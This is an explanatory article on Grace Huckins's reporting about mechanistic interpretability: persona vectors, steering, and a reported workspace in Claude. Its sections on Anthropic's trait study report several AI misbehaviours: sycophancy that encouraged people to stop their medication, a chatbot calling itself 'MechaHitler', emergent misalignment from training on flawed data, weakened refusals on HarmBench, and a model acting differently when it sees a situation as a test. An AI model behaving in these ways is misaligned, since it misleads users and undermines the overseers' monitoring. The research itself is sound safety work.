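# Grace Huckins's reporting on how researchers look inside large language models

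## Who Grace Huckins is and what looking inside a language model means

Grace Huckins has a doctorate in neuroscience and covers artificial intelligence for *MIT Technology Review*. Some of their reporting is about researchers who try to explain large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by examining the calculations inside them. Companies can build these models without knowing in any detail how they arrive at their answers. The study of how they do so is called mechanistic interpretability, and some of its methods come from neuroscience.

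Huckins began that doctorate, in neuroscience and philosophy, at Stanford University in 2018. They worked in Russ Poldrack's laboratory on the use of machine learning in brain imaging. A student profile, Stanford University's *Grace Huckins*, describes research aimed at building interpretable models of imaging data from people with and without mental illness, and working out how such models could yield explanations of mental illness that patients could use. In a later interview, Stanford University's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?*, Huckins recalled thinking in those years that the field was "valorizing prediction for its own sake". Researchers were training programs to predict from a brain scan whether a person had depression. A diagnostic interview does that more cheaply, and the predictions revealed little about how depression works in the brain, partly because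 some of the programs were so hard to interpret, a problem Huckins had therefore met before they began to write about chatbots.

Huckins also freelanced as a science writer during their doctorate, for *WIRED*, *Scientific American* and *MIT Technology Review* among others, and in 2024 they won one of the top Schmidt Awards for science communication from the US National Academies. They submitted their dissertation that year and then turned to AI, as they told Hamilton (2025) in *Explaining the Brain*. In 2025 they won the Nine Dots Prize, which invites answers to a set question and pays the winner $100,000 to turn their answer into a book for Cambridge University Press. The question was "Is data failing us?", and more than 600 people entered. Huckins argued that AI now allows practical advances without a matching gain in understanding. In June 2025 they were still freelancing and teaching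 first-year students at Stanford. By the January/February 2026 issue, the masthead of *MIT Technology Review* listed them as a reporter for AI. Their prize book, *The Prediction Revolution* (2026), is 172 pages long and came out on 3 December.

Their published work on the inner workings of AI systems, or close to that subject, includes:

- 16 October 2023: Huckins's *Minds of machines* (2023), a feature on how anyone could tell whether an AI system is conscious.
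- July 2025: a piece on scientists who use AI models to study the human mind.
- August 2025: a report on a study in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, linked character traits such as sycophancy to patterns of activity inside a model.
- 30 November 2026: an extract from the book, under the title "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?" According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), it asks whether people could make sense of what a neural network has learned about the physical world even if researchers managed to extract it.

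Two of the magazine's best-known pieces on the field are by Will Douglas Heaven, its senior editor for AI, rather than Huckins. They are the entry on mechanistic interpretability in the 2026 list of "10 Breakthrough Technologies" and the July 2026 report on a hidden workspace inside Claude.

In *Minds of machines*, the earliest piece on the list, Huckins wrote that "opening up the machine" might help to settle whether an AI system is conscious, but only "if you know how to interpret what you're looking at". This difficulty of interpretation recurs in the later pieces. Researchers who look inside a language model see a very large quantity of numbers.

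### From text to the next word

Given some text, a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. In GPT-3, a 2020 model whose dimensions OpenAI published, each vector has 12,288 numbers. At this stage, the program looks up the same vector for "bank" whether the text is about rivers or money.

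The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. In each layer an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can change in the light of an earlier "river". After that, a set of simulated neurons works on each position separately. A neuron multiplies every number in the incoming vector (x) by a weight of its own (w), adds up the results together with a constant (b), and puts the total through a simple function (f):

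a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which measures how active the neuron is on this input. In the simplest common version, f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a toy neuron might have three inputs, weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.5. If the incoming vector is (0.5, −1, 2), the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5, and the activation is 0.5. If the incoming vector is (−1, 0.5, 0.2), the total is −1.9 and the activation is zero. At each position, a layer adds the outputs of its attention and its neurons to the vector, and the next layer starts from the sum.

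After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position and computes from it a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "Paris" with a score of 3, "Lyon" with 1 and "the" with 0. The probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one until the chatbot's reply is complete.

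The weights stay the same from one text to the next, while the activations change with every token. Training sets the weights. They begin as random values, and the network predicts tokens in an enormous body of existing text. After each batch, the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. Developers then adjust the weights further to make the model behave like an assistant, but no one decides at any stage what a particular neuron should respond to.

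### Why the numbers are not an explanation

Whoever runs a language model can see every neuron, connection and activation, which is more access than a neuroscientist has to a brain. *The Story So Far*, an older post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents it as natural to expect that someone with this access could reverse-engineer the whole model. Size makes this difficult. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and about 4.7 million neurons in its layers, and each neuron has a separate activation for each token. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 4.7 billion activations, all of them unlabeled.

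Much smaller networks can also be hard to understand. In the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images, but it went wrong when the vehicle came to a bridge. Pomerleau had access to all the weights, yet according to Scientific American, the cause emerged only after extensive tests of how the software responded to different images. The network had been using the roadside grass to tell which way the road went, and the bridge looked different.

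"It steers by the grass" is a short explanation that also applies to roads the vehicle has not yet driven on. It also gives researchers a remedy, which is to train the network on roads without grass. The full list of weights determines the same behaviour, and a computer can use it to work out what the network will do with any given image, but a person reading the list will not be able to tell that the network relies on grass. Networks of this kind spread what they have learned across many weights. A single neuron may also respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a catalogue that gave each neuron one meaning would describe it incorrectly.

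Researchers in the field admit that they have far to go. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard University, compared the work to gardening, because a gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it and still have no idea how the plant works. Naomi Saphra, who had by then spent over a decade on interpretability, told Quanta Magazine (2025), "We don't know what makes a language model tick." Saphra also thinks that researchers have to understand a model's origins to know why anything in it works. On her view, describing the finished network isn't enough. Pomerleau's case gives this view some support, because the network's habit of following the grass makes sense only in light of the roads it was trained on.

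Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Wattenberg and many other researchers from universities and companies contributed to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long survey of what the field has yet to solve. The survey defines the field's goal as understanding the mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities, and treats that understanding as a means to further ends. Some of these ends are scientific and others practical. *The Story So Far* mentions that an account of how AI works might bear on human cognition. The post also describes how researchers might find the parts of a model responsible for dishonesty, hallucination or bias and then redesign them.

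### Locating, tracing and changing

"Looking inside" a language model can mean asking at least three questions: where the network represents a concept, which computation uses it, and whether changing it changes the output. Answering one does not guarantee an answer to the others, and much confusion about interpretability results comes from treating them as the same question.

To locate a concept such as France, a researcher can collect a few thousand sentences, half of them about France, and run them through the model. At one chosen layer, the researcher records each sentence's activity pattern, a vector of the activations of many neurons. The researcher then trains a simple statistical classifier to separate the two groups of patterns. If it also sorts new sentences correctly, that layer holds information about whether a sentence concerns France. McGrath and colleagues did something similar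 in 2021 with AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind. They looked for a broad range of human chess concepts in the network and reported "when and where these concepts are represented", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* "When" refers to the stage of training at which a concept appears.

A result of this kind is a correlation, and it can mislead in two ways. The classifier may have picked up something that merely goes along with the concept, such as French surnames, but choosing the sentences carefully can deal with that. The harder problem is that the layer may contain the information without it affecting what the model does next, just as a speedometer needle tracks a car's speed without controlling it.

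Researchers can partly answer this by tracing the computation. Multiplying a neuron's activation by its outgoing weights gives the amount the neuron adds to the vector at its position. A researcher can then calculate roughly how much that amount directly raised the score for "Paris". The same arithmetic links neurons in earlier layers to neurons in later ones, and researchers call a connected set of parts that together perform a task a circuit. The calculations quickly become unwieldy because a neuron in the tenth layer of GPT-3, for example, can affect the output through any of the 86 layers above it. A trace made on one sentence also may not hold for the next.

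The most direct test is to intervene on the model's activations. A researcher can set an activation to zero, replace it with the value it had when the model processed a different text, or add a chosen vector v to the activity pattern x, so that the model continues from x + αv, where α sets how strongly v is added. Adding or subtracting a vector to change behaviour is called steering. In the France example, the researcher might replace the activity pattern at "France" with the pattern at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", without changing the text. If the model now gives "Rome", the pattern carried the identity of the country and later layers used it. If the model still gives "Paris", the information that mattered was somewhere else or in more than one place. Pomerleau's tests varied the network's input images, whereas an intervention on activations keeps the input fixed and changes the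 computation between input and output. Researchers can therefore use it to distinguish between two internal explanations that predict the same response to every image or sentence anyone has tried.

Interventions need controls. Almost any large disturbance will change what a model writes, so a steering vector has to do better than a random vector of the same length. Removing a neuron may have no visible effect even if the model was using it, because other neurons can supply the same information. An intervention can also push a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. The experiment then shows what the vector can do, but not whether the model relies on anything like it in normal use. The same question applies to newer work, such as the experiments that Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Large language models* described in November 2026, in which researchers inject "thoughts" into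 models to test how far the models can introspect.

How much of this evidence a researcher needs depends on the purpose. Anthropic's account of its trait study, quoted in the LessWrong post *Persona vectors Anthropic paper*, lists several uses for the patterns it found. One is to monitor whether a model's personality is shifting during a conversation or over the course of training. A correlation is enough for that, provided it holds in conversations unlike those the researchers tested it on. Another use is to reduce or prevent unwanted shifts, which requires the pattern to be among the causes of the behaviour.

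## Linking patterns of activity to a model's character traits

*Forcing LLMs to be evil during training can make them nicer in the long run*, Huckins's August 2025 article on Anthropic's trait study, opens with two chatbots that had misbehaved earlier that year. In April, an update made ChatGPT so eager to please that it endorsed bad business ideas and encouraged people to stop taking psychiatric medication. A few months later Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Both companies quickly reversed the changes. Jack Lindsey, who led the study at Anthropic, told Huckins that such cases had partly inspired it. If researchers could find the basis of a model's persona in the network, they might learn why the persona changes and how to control it.

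Huckins writes that earlier research had linked features of a model's output, such as talk of weddings or persistent flattery, to patterns of activity among its simulated neurons. Huckins describes each pattern as a long string of numbers, one per neuron. In the study, however, the numbers come from the vector that each layer passes on, so many neurons contribute to each number.

Huckins wrote that traits are "associated with" these patterns. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the company's summary of the paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, goes further and describes patterns that "control" a model's character traits. Huckins also quoted an outside researcher, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who thought that talking about personas is sometimes appropriate but warned that nobody knows whether a model has anything like a persona inside it.

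### Computing and using a persona vector

The method starts from the name of a trait and a short description of it. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned these into pairs of opposing instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also wrote 40 neutral questions, including one about how to treat animals. The model being studied answered each question ten times under each instruction, and GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the answers showed the trait.

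The scores matter because a model with instructions to be evil may refuse. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, rebuilt the procedure for a small Llama model and scored answers from 0 to 100. They kept an answer to a trait instruction only if it scored above 50, and an answer to the opposite instruction only if it scored below 50. For each remaining answer they averaged the activity pattern over all its tokens. They then averaged over the answers in each group and subtracted:

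v = mean(with trait) − mean(without trait)

The result, v, is the persona vector. The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common, such as the language and the subject of the questions, but keeps anything else that varies with the trait. If the evil answers are also shorter and ruder, v will reflect those differences too.

An invented example with two numbers per pattern, where a real model has thousands, makes the arithmetic visible. Say the mean is (0.9, 0.2) for answers with the trait and (0.3, 0.4) for answers without it. Then v = (0.6, −0.2). To monitor the model, a researcher takes a new activity pattern h and calculates how far it extends in the direction of v, which is its projection:

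s = (h · v) / |v|

Here h · v means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v, about 0.63. A new pattern of (0.8, 0.1) gives (0.48 − 0.02) / 0.63, or about 0.73. The mean pattern without the trait projects to 0.16 and the mean pattern with it to 0.79, so the new pattern looks much more like the answers that show the trait.

To steer the model, the researcher replaces h with h + αv. With α = −0.9, the pattern (0.8, 0.1) becomes (0.26, 0.28), and its projection drops to 0.16. The mean pattern without the trait, (0.3, 0.4), has exactly the same projection. The steered pattern is still some way from that mean, because quite different patterns can have the same projection.

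Chen and colleagues tried this on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 7 and 8 billion weights. They focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information), but also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the evil vector made a model write about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. In the monitoring tests, the projection at the end of the prompt rose before the model gave an answer with the trait. Lindsey told Huckins that this might lead to a system that alerts users when a chatbot is flattering them or making things up. However, the test instructions ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and such large contrasts are easier to detect than a slow drift in an ordinary conversation.

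### Steering after training and during it

Chen and colleagues also wanted to prevent training from producing these traits. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated settings, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers built datasets that have this effect. One contained wrong answers to maths questions, and models trained on it gave evil, sycophantic and hallucinated responses.

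They first let the training finish, then subtracted the persona vector whenever the model generated text. The traits weakened, but the model also did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Huckins also cited Aaron Mueller of Boston University, who pointed out that steering takes extra computation every time the model runs, which adds up when a chatbot has hundreds of thousands of users.

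The second approach, preventative steering, is the one in Huckins's headline. The researchers added the vector for the unwanted trait while the model was training on the bad data, then stopped adding it afterwards. Anthropic reports that the models kept their good behaviour with "little-to-no degradation" in MMLU scores. Lindsey told Huckins that a model learns many things from the data, including to be evil, and that it does not have to learn the evil part if the researchers supply it.

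Suppose, using the invented numbers, that the flawed answers are most probable at a projection of 0.79 and the model starts at 0.16. Ordinary training will change the weights until they supply the missing 0.63. If the training program supplies it instead by adding v, the projection is 0.79 from the start. Training then doesn't push the weights along v, though they can still change to fit whatever else is in the data. Once the developers stop adding v, the projection returns to 0.16. A real network is less tidy, because training can also produce the trait through other directions or layers.

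Two later experiments fit the explanation. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Andy Arditi applied the method to medical data that do not encourage the traits. The added vector pulls the model away from the correct answers on such data, so training should push the weights the other way to compensate. Scores for sycophancy and hallucination did fall, from a low starting level to about zero. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the researchers did the reverse by steering Qwen2.5 away from a misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice. The misalignment spread further, as one would expect if the weights had to change more to fit the data.

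Chen and Arditi also measured how much a model can still learn under preventative steering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. New facts can cause the same problem as bad data, because a model that learns to state things it did not know may become more likely to state false things. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 per cent, but the model also hallucinated more. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was 37 per cent with steering after training and 79 per cent with preventative steering.

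Knowledge tests would miss other kinds of damage, such as a model no longer refusing harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on the two original models and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and checked for this as well. Without steering, training on the bad data raised trait scores to between 89 and 100 per cent. The table gives their results at the strongest steering they tried. "Harmful requests" is the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests.

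| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

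MMLU scores hardly moved, as in the original study, but the trait receded only partly, possibly because Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi's follow-up steered all of them. The hallucination vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. This mostly made the models safer, probably because the hallucination data had weakened their refusals and steering counteracted the damage. For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. The 14-billion-weight model, for example, finished with the same HarmBench score it started with, but in another test it complied with 59 per cent of the unsafe requests, up from 42. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

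Chen and colleagues also used v to screen data before training models on it. They compared the activity pattern for the answer in a dataset with the pattern for the answer the model would have given itself, and calculated how far the difference pointed along v. Training on real conversations that scored high on this measure for sycophancy made models more sycophantic. Some of these conversations were requests for romantic roleplay, which another language model, used as a filter, had not flagged.

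### The worry about giving a model the bad trait

Some safety researchers disliked the idea of deliberately switching on a bad trait. Changlin Li of the AI Safety Awareness Project told NBC News that he feared supplying the trait might help a model get better at gaming the system. Li also said that many people in the field want to keep the tools that monitor for bad behaviour out of training. These remarks appear in NBC News Clone's *Scientists want to prevent AI from going rogue*, a reworded version of the NBC News report.

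Lindsey replied that the method is like "giving a model a fish instead of teaching it to fish", as quoted by the marketing blog Winsome Marketing. An outside force that Lindsey called an "evil sidekick" supplies the bad behavior during training, and the developers remove it before anyone uses the model.

This addresses the first concern better than the second. If training never builds the trait into the weights, removing v removes the trait. But a developer who has trained with v has less reason to trust it as a monitor afterwards, because any tendency that training did build in may lie in a direction that v does not capture. Developers can reduce this risk by checking the finished model in another way, such as by scoring its answers.

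A related technique, described in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), also reduces emergent misalignment. It adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data and leaves it out afterwards. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers used the technique on data that had led a model to identify itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers. It suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs, but when they put the training instruction back, the persona returned in nearly every answer. Preventative steering may not have the same weakness, because a user could type such an instruction but only someone with access to the activations can add v. It would still be worth testing whether ordinary text that produces a pattern like v can bring the trait back.

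### What steering leaves unexplained

Anthropic takes the steering results as evidence of "a cause-and-effect relation" between the vectors and a model's expressed character. The results don't show that the model relies on these vectors when it isn't being steered, and Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering experiments cannot establish this.

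In their argument, making a small change αv to the activity pattern changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where J is a table of how much each score depends on each number in the pattern. If the later layers ignore some other vector u, so that Ju = 0, then adding v + u changes the output exactly as much as adding v does. In the invented example, suppose that the later layers ignored the second number. The vectors (0.6, −0.2) and (0.6, 5) point in very different directions, but they would steer the model identically, and no test of its answers could reveal which of them it normally uses.

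Venkatesh and Kurapath then tested two models on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at right angles to v made a negligible difference to the steered answers. They also extracted a second vector for each trait with a different statistical method. The two vectors often pointed in unrelated directions, and in one case in nearly opposite ones, but their effects were nearly equal. Two vectors will also have equal effects if neither does much, so this last result is less decisive than it looks. The mathematical argument is limited too, because it holds only for weak steering and requires directions that the later layers ignore whatever the text. Even so, it suggests that showing a vector changes a trait is not enough to show that the vector is how the model represents the trait.

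A vector may also affect traits other than the one it is named for. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), researchers used a different method from Chen's to make vectors for five traits of a model that works with software tools. All five mainly made the model act more on its own and ask the user less. The vector for persistence affected autonomy more than twice as strongly as it affected persistence. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered models towards traits such as altruism in simple strategic games. They found that what a model wrote about its choices could differ from the choices it made, which a score based only on the text would have missed.

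Even a perfectly specific vector is only a mean difference, so it would not show which neurons and attention operations produce the pattern of activity, what in a conversation triggers them, or how later layers turn the pattern into flattering words. Researchers would have to trace the circuit to find out. The data-screening results give a little more information about where a trait comes from, because they identify the training examples that strengthen it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a broader account: a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, bad data bring out a character the model could already simulate, which would explain why a few wrong maths answers can have such wide effects.

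### Larger models and practical use

Huckins's article ends with Lindsey's caution that the models in the study were much smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and that everything might change at a larger scale. Lindsey and others have since worked with larger models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 27, 32 and 70 billion weights. They had each model play up to 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average pattern for these roles from the pattern for the model's normal behaviour. The resulting vector measures how much a model is acting as its usual assistant self. One of the models already had a closely matching set of directions before its developers trained it to be an assistant, which gives some support to the account by Marks and colleagues.

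Lu and colleagues also looked for the slow drift that the original monitoring tests had not covered. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the projection stayed in its normal range. It fell when the user talked about emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. A low projection in one turn was moderately correlated with more harmful answers in the next (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

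To counter the drift, they used a gentler form of steering that intervenes only when the projection falls below a set minimum and adds just enough to restore it. This cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in the two models they tested, on prompts that tried to elicit such answers by giving the model a role. Scores on four tests of ability did not fall. Intervening selectively may explain why this method avoided the loss of ability that Chen and colleagues found when they subtracted a vector from every pattern.

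Such vectors also work in at least one leading commercial model. Anthropic made mean-difference vectors for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to represent whether the model was treating a situation as a test. Weakening these vectors made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse, while unrelated control vectors had smaller effects or none that the researchers could distinguish from chance. A similar vector, used only as a detector, was noisy and agreed only weakly with another method of reading the same activations. These experiments did not test preventative steering in a model of this size.

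Success also varies by trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits on two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Many desirable traits, including all nine task-related ones, were already so strong that steering added little. Sycophancy, hallucination and exaggeration were easy to increase. For "evil", the standard method failed on gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write any evil answers, so there were no such answers to average. But a vector from a retrained version of the model worked when the researchers added it to the original. The refusals had therefore blocked the measurement without removing the capacity, and a developer would have been wrong to take the failed extraction as a sign of safety.

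Karny and colleagues created a tool that shows ordinary users persona vector scores for a chatbot before their first conversation with it. The tool calculates these scores by projecting the chatbot's written instructions onto vectors for traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Pataranutaporn told MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) that they chose to show the scores at this stage because people can still prevent problems then. In their study, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. The study compared participants' judgments with the vectors' own scores, so this finding depends on how well those scores predict a chatbot's behaviour. Participants who saw the display trusted their chatbots more, and revised their instructions in much the same way as participants who did not see it.

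## Borrowing from neuroscience to study language models

Huckins used the vocabulary of brain research to describe character traits as patterns of activity among simulated neurons. Their 2023 feature on machine consciousness, in MIT Technology Review, compares brains and language models more directly, mostly to point out differences. It describes a test that Italian and Belgian neuroscientists had developed a decade earlier. The neuroscientists stimulated people's brains by holding a magnetic wand near the head (transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS) and recorded the resulting activity. From the recordings alone, they could tell conscious people from those who were deeply asleep or under anaesthesia. They could also tell a vegetative state, in which a patient is awake but not conscious, from locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is conscious but cannot move. Huckins thought the test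 meant little for AI, since GPT models "don't have a brain that can be stimulated by a TMS wand".

Language models have no brain to stimulate, but researchers can disturb a model's activations and record how the disturbance spreads. Huckins raises a larger problem with applying a brain test for consciousness to AI. Scientists would first need to know why certain brain structures contribute to consciousness, in terms general enough to fit any system. Neuroscientists can check the test on people who wake up and describe what they experienced, but nobody has a comparable set of language models already known to be conscious or not.

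TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, an article about work at Anthropic, also describes the field as "a kind of 'neuroscience' for AI", so the general comparison is not unique to Huckins. How well it fits depends on the method.

### Recording, stimulating and removing

The largest difference is in how much researchers can record. A program can save every activation in a language model, while an electrode probe picks up hundreds or perhaps thousands of the about 86 billion neurons in a human brain. A scanner covers the whole brain, but it measures blood oxygen, and each point in the image averages over many neurons and several seconds.

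A researcher can run the same text through a language model twice and get the same activations, apart from small rounding errors. A person's brain is never in quite the same state twice, and someone shown a picture again has already seen it, so neuroscientists average over many trials. With a model, a researcher can also run two copies that differ in a single activation and attribute every later difference to that change.

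Huckins's feature describes how neuroscientists such as Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University get around part of this difficulty. Eating chocolate and eating broccoli are different experiences, but they also send different signals from the tongue, so either could explain a difference between two brain scans. In vision studies, researchers can show each eye a different picture. People see one picture and then the other, although neither picture has changed, so the input cannot explain what changes in the brain at that moment. Replacing a language model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "Italy" while keeping the text the same follows the same logic, though Huckins does not draw this parallel. Researchers working on a model can also choose what changes and when.

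Steering a language model corresponds to stimulating a brain. Steering is more precise, because it changes only the numbers the researcher picks, while a magnetic pulse reaches a whole patch of the brain's surface. But that precision doesn't solve the problem of interpreting the results. If a surgeon makes a patient's arm move by stimulating a point in the brain, it doesn't follow that the patient's own decisions to move begin there. Similarly, showing that a persona vector can produce flattery doesn't show that a model normally uses it to flatter.

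Neurologists have also learned what parts of the brain do by seeing what patients lose when those parts are damaged. In a model, researchers can switch off any neuron, see what happens and switch it on again. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how misleading this can be in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated an old computer chip, disabled its transistors one at a time and found that disabling some of them stopped only one of three video games from starting. Each of these transistors does a simple, general job that one game happens to depend on, so it would be a mistake to call some of them the transistors for *Donkey Kong*. Although Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring and could record everything, standard neuroscience methods did not give them a good account of how the chip worked.

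A neuron can matter even if switching it off has no visible effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons in language models to see which ones the models used to recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

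Brains and language models differ, even though researchers can study them with similar methods. A simulated neuron adds up its inputs and produces one number, while a living one fires pulses over time and responds to a range of chemical signals. Huckins also mentions that language models lack substantial feedback connections, which seem essential to consciousness. In the brain, these include connections from "higher" regions to those that handle the senses. Information in a model moves from earlier layers to later ones and returns to the first layer only through the words the model writes.

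### From a chatbot's words to a list of markers

Neuroscientists who study consciousness rely heavily on what people tell them, but what a chatbot says about itself is much weaker evidence. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA had become conscious. Huckins points out that a system like this can "just parrot human statements about consciousness", since it learned from text by conscious people, who often write about being conscious. Denials are no more informative. At the time of the feature, ChatGPT gave a hard-coded denial whenever a user asked if it was conscious, so it would have given the same answer whether or not it was.

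Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, and the physicist Edwin Turner proposed a way to treat an AI's statements about consciousness as evidence. Developers would keep all information about consciousness out of the AI's training, then ask it questions that it could answer only from experience. One question is whether it can follow the plot of *Freaky Friday*, in which a mother and daughter swap bodies. Existing chatbots cannot take the test because they were trained on text about consciousness. Huckins doubts that anyone could screen the training text completely, because even ordinary words such as "mind" and "self" reflect human experience. Dogs and babies would also fail the test, so a system that failed might still be conscious.

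The remaining option is to look inside the machine. Mudrik and a team of philosophers, computer scientists and neuroscientists reviewed the main theories of consciousness and asked what a machine would need to be conscious under each one. They produced a list of markers, which Huckins calls a "report card", that includes certain feedback connections, a global workspace, flexible pursuit of goals and interaction with a real or virtual environment. A marker is evidence of consciousness only if a theory behind it is true, and a system that satisfies more theories is more likely to be conscious.

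The reasoning can be put as a sum over theories (T):

P(conscious) = Σ P(T) × P(conscious, if T is true and the system has these markers)

Someone might give global workspace theory a 20 per cent chance of being right and believe that every other theory they take seriously rules out consciousness in a particular system. Finding a workspace in that system could then raise their estimate of the probability that it is conscious from zero to 20 per cent at most. This limit matters because the theories disagree so widely. According to integrated information theory, for example, no conventional computer can be conscious, whatever its software does. When Mudrik and others tested that theory against global workspace theory in experiments on people, the results did not entirely favour either.

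Huckins reported in 2023 that language models like LaMDA did not appear to have any of the markers, but that the team saw no major technical obstacle to building systems that did.

### A workspace in Claude

Huckins describes global workspace theory as requiring independent modules and a shared space that takes in information from them, selects some of it and broadcasts that to the whole system. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers reported something similar in Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a privileged set of internal patterns, the J-space, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it.

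The J stands for Jacobian, as it does in Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about steering. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output depends on each input. The researchers used it to find a vector for each token in the vocabulary that represents the model's potential to say that token later. By comparing the current activity pattern with these vectors, they can list the words the model is most inclined to say at each layer, including words it never writes. In a Chinese article on the study, *别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭*, Max (2026) likens this to a brain scan. Unlike a scanner, the technique reads the network's activity directly, but it can show only things that a word in the vocabulary can name.

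In one of several experiments Max recounts, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Before the answer, "Soccer" was at the top of the list, and Claude said soccer. When they replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for "Rugby" and changed nothing else, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. The swap would have made no difference if the J-space merely recorded a decision the model had reached elsewhere. In another experiment, they warned Claude that someone might have injected a thought, then added the pattern for "lightning" while Claude read the question. Claude reported a thought about lightning, and the test also worked for many other concepts.

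Other experiments tested Claude's control over what appears in its J-space. In one, Claude copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. "Nine" appeared in the J-space, followed a few layers later by "seven", though the text Claude wrote contained no arithmetic. When the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, it appeared less strongly than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more strongly than when they didn't mention it. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

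It is not very surprising that Claude can report these patterns, because the technique searches for patterns likely to turn into words. The arithmetic result is stronger evidence, because the model did not need to say "nine". The sport experiment is a well-controlled intervention. Its two patterns differ in content but not in strength, so it is hard to attribute the result to a general disturbance.

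It is unclear whether the J-space is a workspace in the full sense of the theory. Every later layer in a language model receives the whole vector that earlier layers have passed on, so in one sense everything in that vector is already broadcast. The J-space would be distinct if more of the later processing used its contents, or used them more flexibly. It is also unclear what in the model would correspond to the theory's independent modules.

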